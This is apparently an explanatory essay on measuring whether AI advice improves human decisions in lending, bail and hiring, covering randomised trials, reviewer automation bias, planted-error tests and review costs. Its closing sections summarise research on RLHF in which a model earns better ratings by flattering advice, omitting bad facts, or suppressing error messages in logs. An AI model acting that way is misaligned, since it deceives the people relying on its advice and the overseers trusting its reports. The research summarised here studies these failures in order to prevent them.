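If 40 of the 200 loans default, the estimated rate is 20%. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 5.5 points either way. The true rate for all recommended refusals is probably between 14.5% and 25.5%. To halve the margin, the lender would have to make 800 such loans and accept about 160 defaults.

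The lender loses $60,000 on the 40 defaults and earns $38,400 in interest from the other 160 borrowers, so the experiment costs it $21,600. Although 80% of the borrowers repaid, the AI was right to recommend refusing them as a group, because the loans lost money on average.

The average default rate may hide some applicants who are worth approving. Suppose the lender divides the 200 loans in advance into the 100 that the AI rated less risky and the 100 it rated more risky, and finds 6 defaults in the first group and 34 in the second. With 95% confidence, the default rate for the less risky half is below about 13%, so those applicants are worth approving, though the lender would have kept refusing them without the lottery. If they make up 2,000 of the applications the lender refuses each month, and 6% is close to the true rate, approving them would earn about $270,000 a month.

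This method needs fewer assumptions than the others, but the officers have to make the loan whenever the lottery selects someone. If they quietly turn down the worst of the 200, the sample is no longer random. Collections staff shouldn't know which loans came from the lottery, because they might chase those borrowers sooner and change the default rate that the lender is trying to measure. The results apply to the applicants and economy of that year, so the lender would need to repeat the exercise.

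The harder question is whether the lender should do this to people. The 40 borrowers who default may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, and the lender expected about that many defaults when it made the loans. They asked for the money, but they probably took the approval to mean that the lender thought they could repay. The other 160 get a loan they wanted and could afford, and later applicants benefit if the lender corrects its model. Refusing all such applicants is hardly neutral either, because nobody has tested whether the refusals are sound.

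Approving some small loans at random seems justified if the lender bears most of the losses. The lender could tell applicants that it does this, exclude anyone who would be ruined by a default, and write off defaulted debts without reporting them to credit agencies. It shouldn't promise the write-off in advance, since that would give people a reason not to repay. Lending $500 instead of $2,000 would reduce the harm, but smaller loans are easier to repay, so their default rate would understate the risk of larger ones. The lender should also check that the law permits it to make loans it expects to lose money on.

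Some applicants will object to the lottery. Someone with a 15% risk could fairly ask why she was refused when a person with a 40% risk got a loan. The lender could answer this in part by giving people near the approval threshold a better chance and weighting the results to compensate. It shouldn't reduce anyone's chance to zero because the AI gives them a poor rating, since the AI's worst mistakes may be about those people.

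None of this would justify releasing a random sample of defendants whom a judge considers dangerous. Doing so might lead to 40 violent crimes against people who had no part in the decision.

### A randomised trial of pretrial risk scores

Researchers can randomise the advice instead of the decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025). The score uses a person's age and nine factors from their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which releases the person without a deposit.

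For each arrestee, the judge had a random 50% chance of being shown the recommendation. The judge made every decision, so nobody was released or had to pay bail by chance alone. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, and its main outcome is whether the person committed a new crime, which 25% did. A decision counts as an error if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or sets cash bail for someone who wouldn't have committed one on a signature bond. The second kind of error can't be observed, because nobody can see how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

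The researchers get around this by comparing the two groups. In the loan example, suppose officers without the AI approve 600 of 1,000 random applicants, of whom 36 default and 564 repay. Officers with the AI approve 620 of another 1,000, of whom 30 default and 590 repay. Because the lender formed the groups at random, each contains the same number of people who would repay, apart from chance. The officers with the AI approved 26 more of these people, so they must have wrongly refused 26 fewer, although the total number of wrong refusals in each group is unknown. They also made 6 fewer bad loans, for a total of 32 fewer errors.

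The comparison works only if the recommendation affects the outcome solely through the decision. It fails if a judge tells an arrestee his score and knowing it changes his behaviour. It also fails if judges learn from the scores and apply what they learned to cases without scores. To make that less likely, the researchers looked only at first arrests.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations didn't significantly improve the accuracy of judges' decisions. Judges who hadn't seen the recommendation decided differently from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, so judges still went against it in roughly a quarter of cases, usually by being more lenient. Neither type of error changed significantly, and the researchers describe the estimates as relatively precise.

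The researchers also estimated how decisions based on the score alone would have turned out. They could only calculate bounds, because some outcomes are missing when the judge and the score disagree. D'Amour shows that the width of the bounds depends on how often the score would have led to release when the judge imposed cash bail. The score was usually harsher than the judges, so in most disagreements the judge had released someone for whom the score recommended cash bail, and the outcome was known. Using the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judges' decisions did, with no clear reduction in crimes by people who were released. Llama 3, a language model that was already dated when the study appeared, produced similar results when the researchers gave it the same information.

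How much worse the score did depends on the weight given to each type of error. If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime, the judges were clearly better. If the two are equally bad, the overall result is uncertain, although the score made significantly more errors than the judges for non-white arrestees. The researchers found no weighting between 0.01 and 100 at which the score was clearly better.

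These interim results come from one county and cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. The judges also had information from the hearing that neither algorithm received, so the trial doesn't show that a better-informed algorithm would do worse. It demonstrates that an organisation can measure whether AI advice helps while people still make every decision.

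### What the data can settle when people know more than the records

Two papers from 2026 examine how much one can conclude from ordinary records, without a trial, when the decision-makers knew things that were not in the records.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, look for cases where one rule beats another whatever the missing outcomes are. They fill in every missing outcome in the way that most favours the current rule and check whether a challenger still wins. Suppose the AI recommends refusing all 1,000 applicants of a certain type, but officers approve 600 of them and 570 repay. The most favourable assumption for the AI is that the other 400 would all have defaulted. Even then, refusing everyone would be wrong 570 times and approving everyone 430 times. If officers had approved just 500 and 475 had repaid,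 refusing everyone would be wrong 475 times and approving everyone 525 times under the same assumption, so we couldn't tell from the records which rule was better.

The paper's main result applies this idea to two groups at once. When the current rule fails the test, the researchers can construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors for both groups, without widening the gap between the shares of each group that get a favourable decision. This holds however the decision-makers chose whom to approve. But every type of applicant must include some observed repayments and some observed defaults, so the result doesn't cover people whom officers always refuse. It also counts all errors equally, while a default costs the lender more than six times what it earns from a repaid loan, so approving all 1,000 applicants in the example could still cause the lender heavy losses. The paper is a preliminary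 draft, and the researchers haven't yet applied the method to real data.

Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an outsider can tell if a decision-maker or an adviser is better informed, when the outsider sees results only for the options the decision-maker chose. In his model, one of them knows everything the other knows and more, and both care only about winning the comparison. For decisions to accept or reject a risky project, he shows that a scoring system can identify the better-informed one in the long run if the adviser speaks first, but not if the decision-maker does. The lender's AI advises first, but the case differs from the model because an officer and an AI will usually each know something the other doesn't.

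Scoring can also make the decisions worse. When two decision-makers choose simultaneously between two options, Babichenko proves that no scoring system can both identify the better-informed one and guarantee more than half of the benefit of the best decisions. Choosing at random already achieves half. The proof covers only simultaneous choices, so it may not apply to an officer who has already seen the AI's advice, but a lender should still be wary of paying officers bonuses for outscoring the AI. If everyone instead does what they think is best, the lender can't tell from the records whether following the adviser would have turned out better.

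## What review costs and how reviewers fail

Random samples, blind ratings and loan lotteries all produce files that somebody has to read. At 15 minutes a file, reading 100 files a month takes 25 hours. Reading all 10,000 would take 2,500 hours, or about 17 people working full-time at 150 hours each.

### The price of a month's review

Reading the files is only part of the cost of review. Suppose the invented lender pays its staff $60 an hour and an outside specialist $200 an hour, and reviews 100 files with the blind procedure described earlier.

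| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 100 files, 15 minutes each | 25 | $1,500 |
| Removing outcomes from the files beforehand, 10 minutes each | 17 | $1,000 |
| Second opinions on 20 files | 5 | $300 |
| Tracing what happened in 10 cases that the records don't settle | 10 | $600 |
| A specialist, such as a discrimination lawyer, on 5 files | 5 | $1,000 |
| Total | 62 | $4,400 |

The value of this review depends on what the lender does with the findings. Suppose the AI overlooks a redundancy notice in 100 applications a month, and those loans lose $108 each on average. Staff could prevent $10,800 of losses by reading all 10,000 files before the loans were paid out, but the reading alone would cost $150,000. The sample will include only about one of the 100 mistakes, so the lender gets very little for its $4,400 unless someone fixes the model. If the supplier does so after seeing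 that mistake, or the next few like it, the lender saves $10,800 every month and about 20 borrowers a month avoid default.

Waiting costs money too. In the town with the closed factory, each month that a correction waits in a queue costs the lender another $21,600, and about 40 more borrowers default. If the lender instead holds applications until someone has checked them, the applicant who needs her car repaired to get to work has to wait for a decision.

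### When output outruns review

At software companies, AI has already increased the amount of work faster than the companies have added reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. Among developers with at least three active months, the monthly average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

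The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number she approved without commenting roughly doubled.

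This barely showed in the company's usual quality figures. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. Reverts include only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, and their share can fall while their number rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests. They conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, which seems right, but that slower damage remains possible.

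The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merges almost nothing without review, whether an AI agent or a person wrote it. Among projects that skip some reviews, agents' changes to tests go unreviewed 69% of the time and their bug fixes 25%, so maintainers seem to skip reviewing the changes they consider least risky. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones on average, and that pull requests from four of the five agents studied get more comments. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects as output grew, so a project that reviews every change may still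 give each line less attention.

If the lender's applications tripled and its reviewer still had 25 hours a month, she could read 300 files for five minutes each or keep reading 100 properly. She should probably stay at 100, because a verdict after five minutes may be worth little. Her estimates would be about as precise as before, since precision depends mostly on how many files she reads, not on their share of the total. A manager can watch for rushed reviews by tracking minutes per file and the share of verdicts that come with a written reason.

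### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers with enough time may still accept the AI's answer too readily. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the AI didn't flag a problem, as when a loan officer overlooks a redundancy notice that the AI didn't mention. In a commission error, a person follows the AI's bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a loan officer refuses an applicant who has just shown her a signed employment contract.

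*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct a discriminatory AI. The 528 participants completed 1,526 simulated hiring rounds, reading five CVs and picking three candidates to interview in each. With no AI advice, or advice that favoured neither group, they chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even though they thought it was poor.

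The researchers made the candidates about equally qualified, so participants may have used the AI to break ties. The experiment therefore shows that people can pass on an AI's bias, but it is a weaker test of whether they would follow that bias against clear evidence. Taking a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing helped modestly, making participants up to 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

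In an experiment closer to the lender's situation, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the professionals were just as likely to follow an AI's recommendations whether or not it was programmed for fairness. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected their decisions.

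A year earlier, the EU Policy Lab (2024) had written that overseers in this study "largely ignored AI advice". Both accounts could be true, since people can ignore most advice and still be as likely to follow bad advice as good. In that case, the professionals' problem was failing to distinguish fair advice from unfair, more than deferring to the AI. The Dane County judges didn't simply defer either, since they went against their risk score in about a quarter of cases. A lender therefore has to measure whether its reviewers are too trusting instead of assuming that they are.

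### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The overall rate at which reviewers agree with the AI is a poor measure of deference. If 2% of recommendations are bad, a perfect reviewer agrees with 98% of all recommendations. A reviewer who catches only half of the bad ones, and never objects to a good one, agrees with 99%, and one who always clicks "agree" without opening the files agrees with 100%.

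A better measure is how often reviewers catch recommendations that the manager knows are wrong. The lender could take old files, replace sound recommendations with bad ones, and mix them into the review queue. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors in a year, her catch rate is 75%, give or take 13 percentage points. The manager also has to count her objections to sound recommendations, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every error.

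Planting errors to test reviewers is safe in after-the-fact review because the reviewer's verdict doesn't release any money. If a lender tests loan officers on live cases, its software must stop a planted approval before the loan goes out. Either way, staff have to remove the planted files before anyone estimates the AI's error rate or trains a model on the verdicts.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that proving automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. This kind of test avoids that difficulty because the manager who plants an error knows the correct decision. People may disagree about the correct decision in a discrimination case, but the lender can plant two files that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the verdicts.

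In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers in the United States check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had suggested the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors. Each worker saw ten tables, and only the last seven counted. Four of those had a wrong suggestion and three had a correct one.

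Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions in the instructions. A lender that planted only typing errors would therefore greatly overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It should also plant errors of judgement, such as a recommendation that treats a temporary contract as a permanent job.

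The researchers also randomised three features of the task:

- Half of the participants had to supply the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and even this small gap disappeared in a fuller statistical model.
- Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, and half saw three correct ones. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the remaining seven.
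- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%. It didn't improve their accuracy, though a larger bonus might have.

Requiring extra work from reviewers who object may do little harm when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. But a bad approval costs the lender far more than a wrong refusal, so it loses a lot of money if reviewers approve bad loans to avoid paperwork. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct them. The lender could also require a written reason for every verdict, including agreement, although the experiment didn't test this.

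The reviewers' attitudes mattered more than the bonus. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers had measured attitudes for fewer than half of the participants. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes people would have made on their own.

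Making people feel accountable for checking may work better than small bonuses. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Suppose a reviewer would have put an applicant's risk of default at 12% on her own, but she sees the AI's estimate of 4% first and settles on 6%. She has moved three-quarters of the way towards the AI's estimate, an effect known as anchoring, but nobody can tell unless she wrote down 12% beforehand. A manager who has both of her estimates can measure how far she moves. If she moves as far towards errors planted in the AI's estimates as towards sound estimates, she isn't learning anything useful from the AI.

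Anchoring can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Suppose an officer judges 400 applications, of which she should refuse 100. Working alone, she wrongly refuses 30 good applications and wrongly approves 30 bad ones. When she sees the AI's recommendations, she wrongly refuses only 10 but wrongly approves 50. She is right 85% of the time either way, but the second set of mistakes will cost the lender much more.

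Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a smaller shift of this kind. They asked 290 people in Britain to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants had no AI help, others got recommendations that were right 70% of the time, and one group got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present.

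To measure the threshold, the researchers calculated c = −½[Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)], where Z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A lower c means a person says yes on weaker evidence. In the loan example, a hit is approving a good application and a false alarm is approving a bad one, and c falls from −0.38 to −0.92. In the experiment, recommendations lowered c by 0.19, and by 0.34 when they came with explanations. Explanations, which regulators often ask for, may therefore make the problem worse.

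Participants who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation kept about the same threshold as those without AI. They took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for participants who got only a recommendation. Knowing the task didn't prevent the shift in threshold, but the participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, and experienced credit analysts might behave differently.

The best-supported remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement first, as the blind procedure does. Green doubts most forms of oversight but cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a preliminary decision.

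### Staying alert when errors are rare

If the AI makes a serious error once in 1,000 recommendations, a reviewer who reads 100 files a month will come across one about every ten months. After hundreds of sound recommendations, she may have stopped looking for errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* illustrates this loss of vigilance with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for its operator to become complacent, and alerted her to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

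Beck and colleagues' catch rates probably overstate how well people do in such conditions, since more than half of the suggestions they scored were wrong. A manager can check whether a reviewer is losing vigilance by comparing how many planted errors the reviewer catches early and late in a session, and from month to month. Time per file is a weaker sign. Participants in Beck's experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones. Their total time had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, although the fuller statistical model did link more time with better results. A long review isn't necessarily careful, though a 20-second verdict on a file that takes 15 minutes to review is suspicious.

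Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert. If the lender adds five to each month's 100 files, the reviewer will come across one about once a week, for an extra $75 of her time. The evidence for this is thin. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading altered cases through a task to see whether people notice and adapt, but they did not run that experiment. The planted errors should vary, or she will learn to spot only the kinds the lender usually plants.

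### Losing the skill to judge

An officer who reads the AI's recommendation on every application may gradually forget how to assess one herself, and a new officer may never learn. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, AI help impaired the understanding, code reading and debugging of software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, and it didn't make them significantly faster on average. This is evidence about beginners, so it bears more on the new officer than on one with 20 years' experience. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

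Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, through a "comprehension audit". An independent auditor chooses a piece of AI research, which may be work that AI mostly carried out, and questions the people responsible for it. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on that work until they understand it. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 at random would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits. Nobody has yet shown that such audits make AI development safer.

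As a simpler test, the lender could give every officer 20 old files each quarter, without the AI's recommendations, and compare her risk estimates with what happened. This would take each officer five hours. Twenty files are too few to rank individuals, but the lender would notice if its officers as a group were getting worse.

To keep officers' skills up, the lender could have them decide a random tenth of live applications without the AI's advice. The lender could then compare decisions made with and without a recommendation, as the Dane County researchers did. But if officers do worse without the AI, this practice would harm applicants in that tenth.

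### Blame for what a reviewer couldn't change

When a human-checked system fails, the reviewer is an easy scapegoat. Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, and the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated properly, but other people had chosen to use such a tool in a largely Black city. Green argues that they were more responsible for the arrest.

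At the lender, an officer who has six minutes for a file that needs 15 might miss the same redundancy notice that the AI missed. If the reviewer records only "officer error", the next officer will still have six minutes. A manager can count how many reviews of bad loans end with a reprimand or a reminder to take care, and how many end with a change to the model, the approval threshold or the workload. If nearly all end with a reprimand or reminder, the lender is probably blaming its staff for things they can't change.

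Bodkin and colleagues would bar companies from using a failed comprehension audit in performance reviews and make an executive responsible for fixing the problem. No one has tested that rule either. The lender can follow it and still draw on the evidence that accountable people check more carefully, by holding officers responsible only for what they control, such as reading the whole file and recording an honest estimate. That would also give officers less reason to agree with the AI just to avoid blame.

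### Green's case against oversight policies

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make a flawed system harder to challenge. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms and found three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, insisting that people keep discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input. He concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of the three requires. An agency can then adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, and blame that person when it fails.

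One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the score's errors. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score never changes a decision, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough.

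Green uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment of a decision, so he is not mainly writing about after-the-fact review. The lender could still misuse such review in the same way, by telling a regulator that an analyst examines 100 files a month while ignoring all her findings.

Some of Green's evidence now looks less one-sided. He cites several studies in which American judges overrode risk scores in harmful ways, usually by detaining people the score would have released. The Dane County judges usually overrode the scores to be more lenient, with no clear increase in crime. But seeing the score didn't significantly improve their decisions, and Green thinks an agency should have to show such an improvement before adopting an algorithm.

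Unreliable reviewers are also more useful after the fact than at the moment of decision. An officer who catches 31% of a certain kind of error before loans go out lets the other 69% through. But if a month's sample contains ten such errors, a reviewer with the same catch rate has about a 98% chance of noticing at least one, which may be enough to start an investigation. If she finds three, the lender can divide three by her catch rate on similar planted errors and estimate that there were about ten. This assumes that her misses are independent, which isn't true if she doesn't understand the rule and therefore misses all ten.

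Green accepts that better training and design may improve oversight, but says how much is an open question. He also complains that oversight policies lack a clear goal. Gaube and colleagues partly address this with a framework in which an organisation first writes down the task and its risks. In their hiring example, one risk is that the AI rates some groups of applicants below their real suitability. Writing this down gives overseers something specific to look for, but doesn't show that they can detect it.

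Green's hardest point to answer is that even perfect oversight can't justify a system that nobody should be using. A reviewer who confirms that the AI predicts defaults accurately may never ask whether the lender should be making such loans. He wants a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, give evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval before using it. The agency would then keep monitoring how staff respond to the algorithm. A private lender is unlikely to hold a public vote on its credit model, but a regulator could demand the same evidence.

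The EU's AI Act does not require tests of human oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's oversight rules into questions for companies, such as which design choices reduce automation bias and whether human disagreements are used in system updates. A company could answer both convincingly without knowing how many errors its overseers catch. The Parliament Magazine article argues that the Act should require tests of human oversight, and an obvious first test would be to plant errors and measure the share that overseers catch.

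## Training a model on judgements made after the outcome

When a developer trains a model on people's verdicts, as in RLHF, it matters a lot when people give those verdicts. If they rate recommendations before the outcome is known, the model may learn to sound right without being right more often.

### How early ratings reward persuasion

Suppose the lender's AI writes a short paragraph to go with each recommendation. One applicant has a 20% risk of default. Loans at that risk lose $108 on average, so the right advice is to refuse. The developer has the AI write two versions of the paragraph and asks a rater which she prefers. The first advises refusal and mentions a redundancy notice. The second advises approval, praises the applicant's steady employment and leaves out the notice. The rater knows nothing else about the applicant. After reading the second version, she puts the risk at 4%.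 Loans at that risk would earn $170 on average.

She is therefore comparing $170 with the $0 from a refusal. If each $100 counts as one point in the standard RLHF formula, she will choose the second version about 85% of the time, and the developer will train the model to write more paragraphs like it. This can happen even if she is careful, because she is rating what she expects, and she bases most of that on what the AI wrote.

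Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that this is a general flaw in rating advice immediately. Whether advice helps or harms depends on what happens when people act on it, and a rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to guess. A model can then raise its ratings by making the rater's guess more optimistic. They call the resulting behaviour "positive illusion", in which the model invents or exaggerates good points and plays down bad ones.

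### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also be wrong about things that have already happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study an AI that can see everything relevant while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about the rest and bases her rating on it. Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then favours the model whose results look best to her, though another model's results may be better.

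In one example, an AI has to install two pieces of software, and the second installation may fail. The AI can run it normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can suppress the error messages. A rater who sees no message can't tell whether the AI skipped the second installation or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she rates a log with no message above one with an error, and the AI learns to suppress errors.

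Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained model with one that is truly optimal:

- Deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates the trained model's results by more, on average, and those results look better to her.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates the trained model's results by less, on average, but those results are actually worse.

Overjustification is a problem even though it gives people more accurate information. The paper compares it to a PhD student's weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If he spends the whole hour proving how hard he worked, the adviser is better informed but they have no time left to plan. The lender's AI would do something similar if, because raters like thorough files, it ordered a $50 employment check on every applicant,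 including those whose payslips already confirm their employment.

Suppose one model looks best to raters but isn't optimal, and the optimal model looks worse to them. Lang and colleagues prove that the best-looking model must then show at least one of these failures, because a model can look better while doing worse only if raters overestimate it more or underestimate it less. For example, say the optimal model earns $100 on every loan but raters think it earns $90, while the RLHF-trained model earns $80 and raters think it earns $110. Raters underestimate the optimal model by $10 and overestimate the RLHF-trained model by $30, so both failures occur. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

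One remedy is to give the training algorithm information about what the rater could see and what she believed about what she could not see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases in which standard RLHF had failed. It produced the optimal behaviour in three, although they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the AI had suppressed errors, so no set of ratings could show how much the rater would have minded the suppression. In practice, a developer would also have to work out what each rater believes, which would be hard.

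The outcome reveals some of what a rater missed. For example, software that never installed won't run, and a loan applicant whose redundancy notice went unmentioned may default.

### Hindsight simulation

Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome and then asking for ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). To use real outcomes, the lender would have to wait a year for ratings and let people act on bad advice to collect examples of it.

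Liang and colleagues start from a person's utility, which is the sum of the rewards she receives at each step after talking to the AI. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. Since the future is uncertain, anyone estimating this utility must average over what might happen. They define two such averages.

- The foresight value is the utility the person expects, given what she believes about the world after talking to the AI.
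- The hindsight value is the utility that a separate simulator predicts. They call the simulator a world model.

The two formulas differ only in whose beliefs they use. For the applicant with a 20% risk, approval has a foresight value of $170 after the rater has read the flattering paragraph, and a hindsight value of −$108 if the simulator has the risk right.

In training, the method works as follows.

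1. The developer picks a case, such as a loan application.
2. The AI gives its recommendation.
3. A person, or a language model playing one, decides what to do.
4. The world model simulates what follows from that decision.
5. A rater sees the simulated outcome, along with the original exchange, and says how satisfied she is or which of two exchanges she prefers.
6. The developer trains the AI on these ratings in the same way as in ordinary RLHF.

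Step 4 works only if the simulator never reads the AI's advice. Suppose the lender uses a language model as the simulator and gives it the whole file, including the AI's paragraph about steady employment. That paragraph will probably lead the simulator to have the borrower repay, so the rater will see a good outcome that the AI's words helped to produce. Liang and colleagues prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The lender would give the simulator only the application, the size of the loan and the officer's decision.

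The advice still affects the outcome, but only through the officer's decision. If a flattering paragraph persuades the officer to approve the loan, the simulator draws a default 20% of the time, however well the paragraph reads. If an honest paragraph leads the officer to refuse the loan, the result is $0, which is better than the −$108 for approving it.

Liang and colleagues conclude that even an inaccurate simulator gives the AI no incentive to distort its predictions. This is true of persuasion, but training can still reward the AI for exploiting mistakes the simulator makes consistently. If the simulator always predicts that taxi drivers will repay, the AI will learn to recommend loans to them, even if it never writes anything misleading. The lender's simulator is especially likely to be wrong about the kinds of applicant its officers have always refused, because the lender has no repayment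 records for them.

The rater in step 5 sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so the conversation can also sway her. A warning about "unforeseeable local conditions" might lead her to judge a default less harshly. The lender could avoid this by asking her to rate the outcome on its own.

### How far ahead the simulation has to look

A simulation has to stop at some point, and the consequences may continue after that. Liang and colleagues work out how much this can matter. Let N be the number of steps after the conversation that the simulation covers, and let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If the developer compares two models using N steps of hindsight, the difference it finds is within

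γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

of the true difference in utility. The formula adds up everything the simulation leaves out. In the first missing step, the two models' rewards can differ by at most r_max − r_min, and discounting multiplies this by γ^(N+1). Each further step can add at most γ times as much as the one before, and the whole series sums to the formula.

They then consider a rater who compares two outcomes using the RLHF formula and calculate how far her choices could differ from those of someone with unlimited hindsight. The table uses γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1. In the last column, one outcome is truly better by one point, so a rater with unlimited hindsight would prefer it 73% of the time.

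| Steps of hindsight (N) | Largest possible error in the difference | Chance that the rater prefers the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100% |
| 10 | 3.1 | 11% to 98% |
| 30 | 0.38 | 65% to 80% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 73% |

With these numbers, two models can never differ by more than 10 in total, so a possible error of 9 gives the rater very little basis for comparing them. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case where N is 0. The problem is harder when later rewards count for more. If γ is 0.99, the possible error after 30 steps is still 73 out of a maximum of 100.

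The bound is a worst case in which consequences go on forever. With a 12-month loan, a 12-month simulation would cover all the consequences for the lender. If the simulation stopped after six months, a borrower who defaults in the seventh would look like a good customer. Covering the consequences for the borrower would take a longer simulation, since a default can stay on her credit record for years.

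The result about raters also assumes that their mistakes are random. It allows for a rater who sometimes prefers the worse outcome, but not for one who consistently leans one way, as real raters do. The bound doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation either. The result is a good argument for looking further ahead, but it can't establish that a given set of hindsight ratings is accurate.

### What the experiments found

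Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping test, each customer had one essential requirement, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot had data on eight features of each product, some marked "not specified", and the customer had to ask about the features. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the customers and the outcomes and supplied the feedback. The researchers trained the chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

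They measured true utility separately from satisfaction. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the essential feature scored −1. Anyone else scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. If the cheapest 8K TV cost $1,438, buying it scored 1, and buying another 8K TV for $1,860 scored 0.77.

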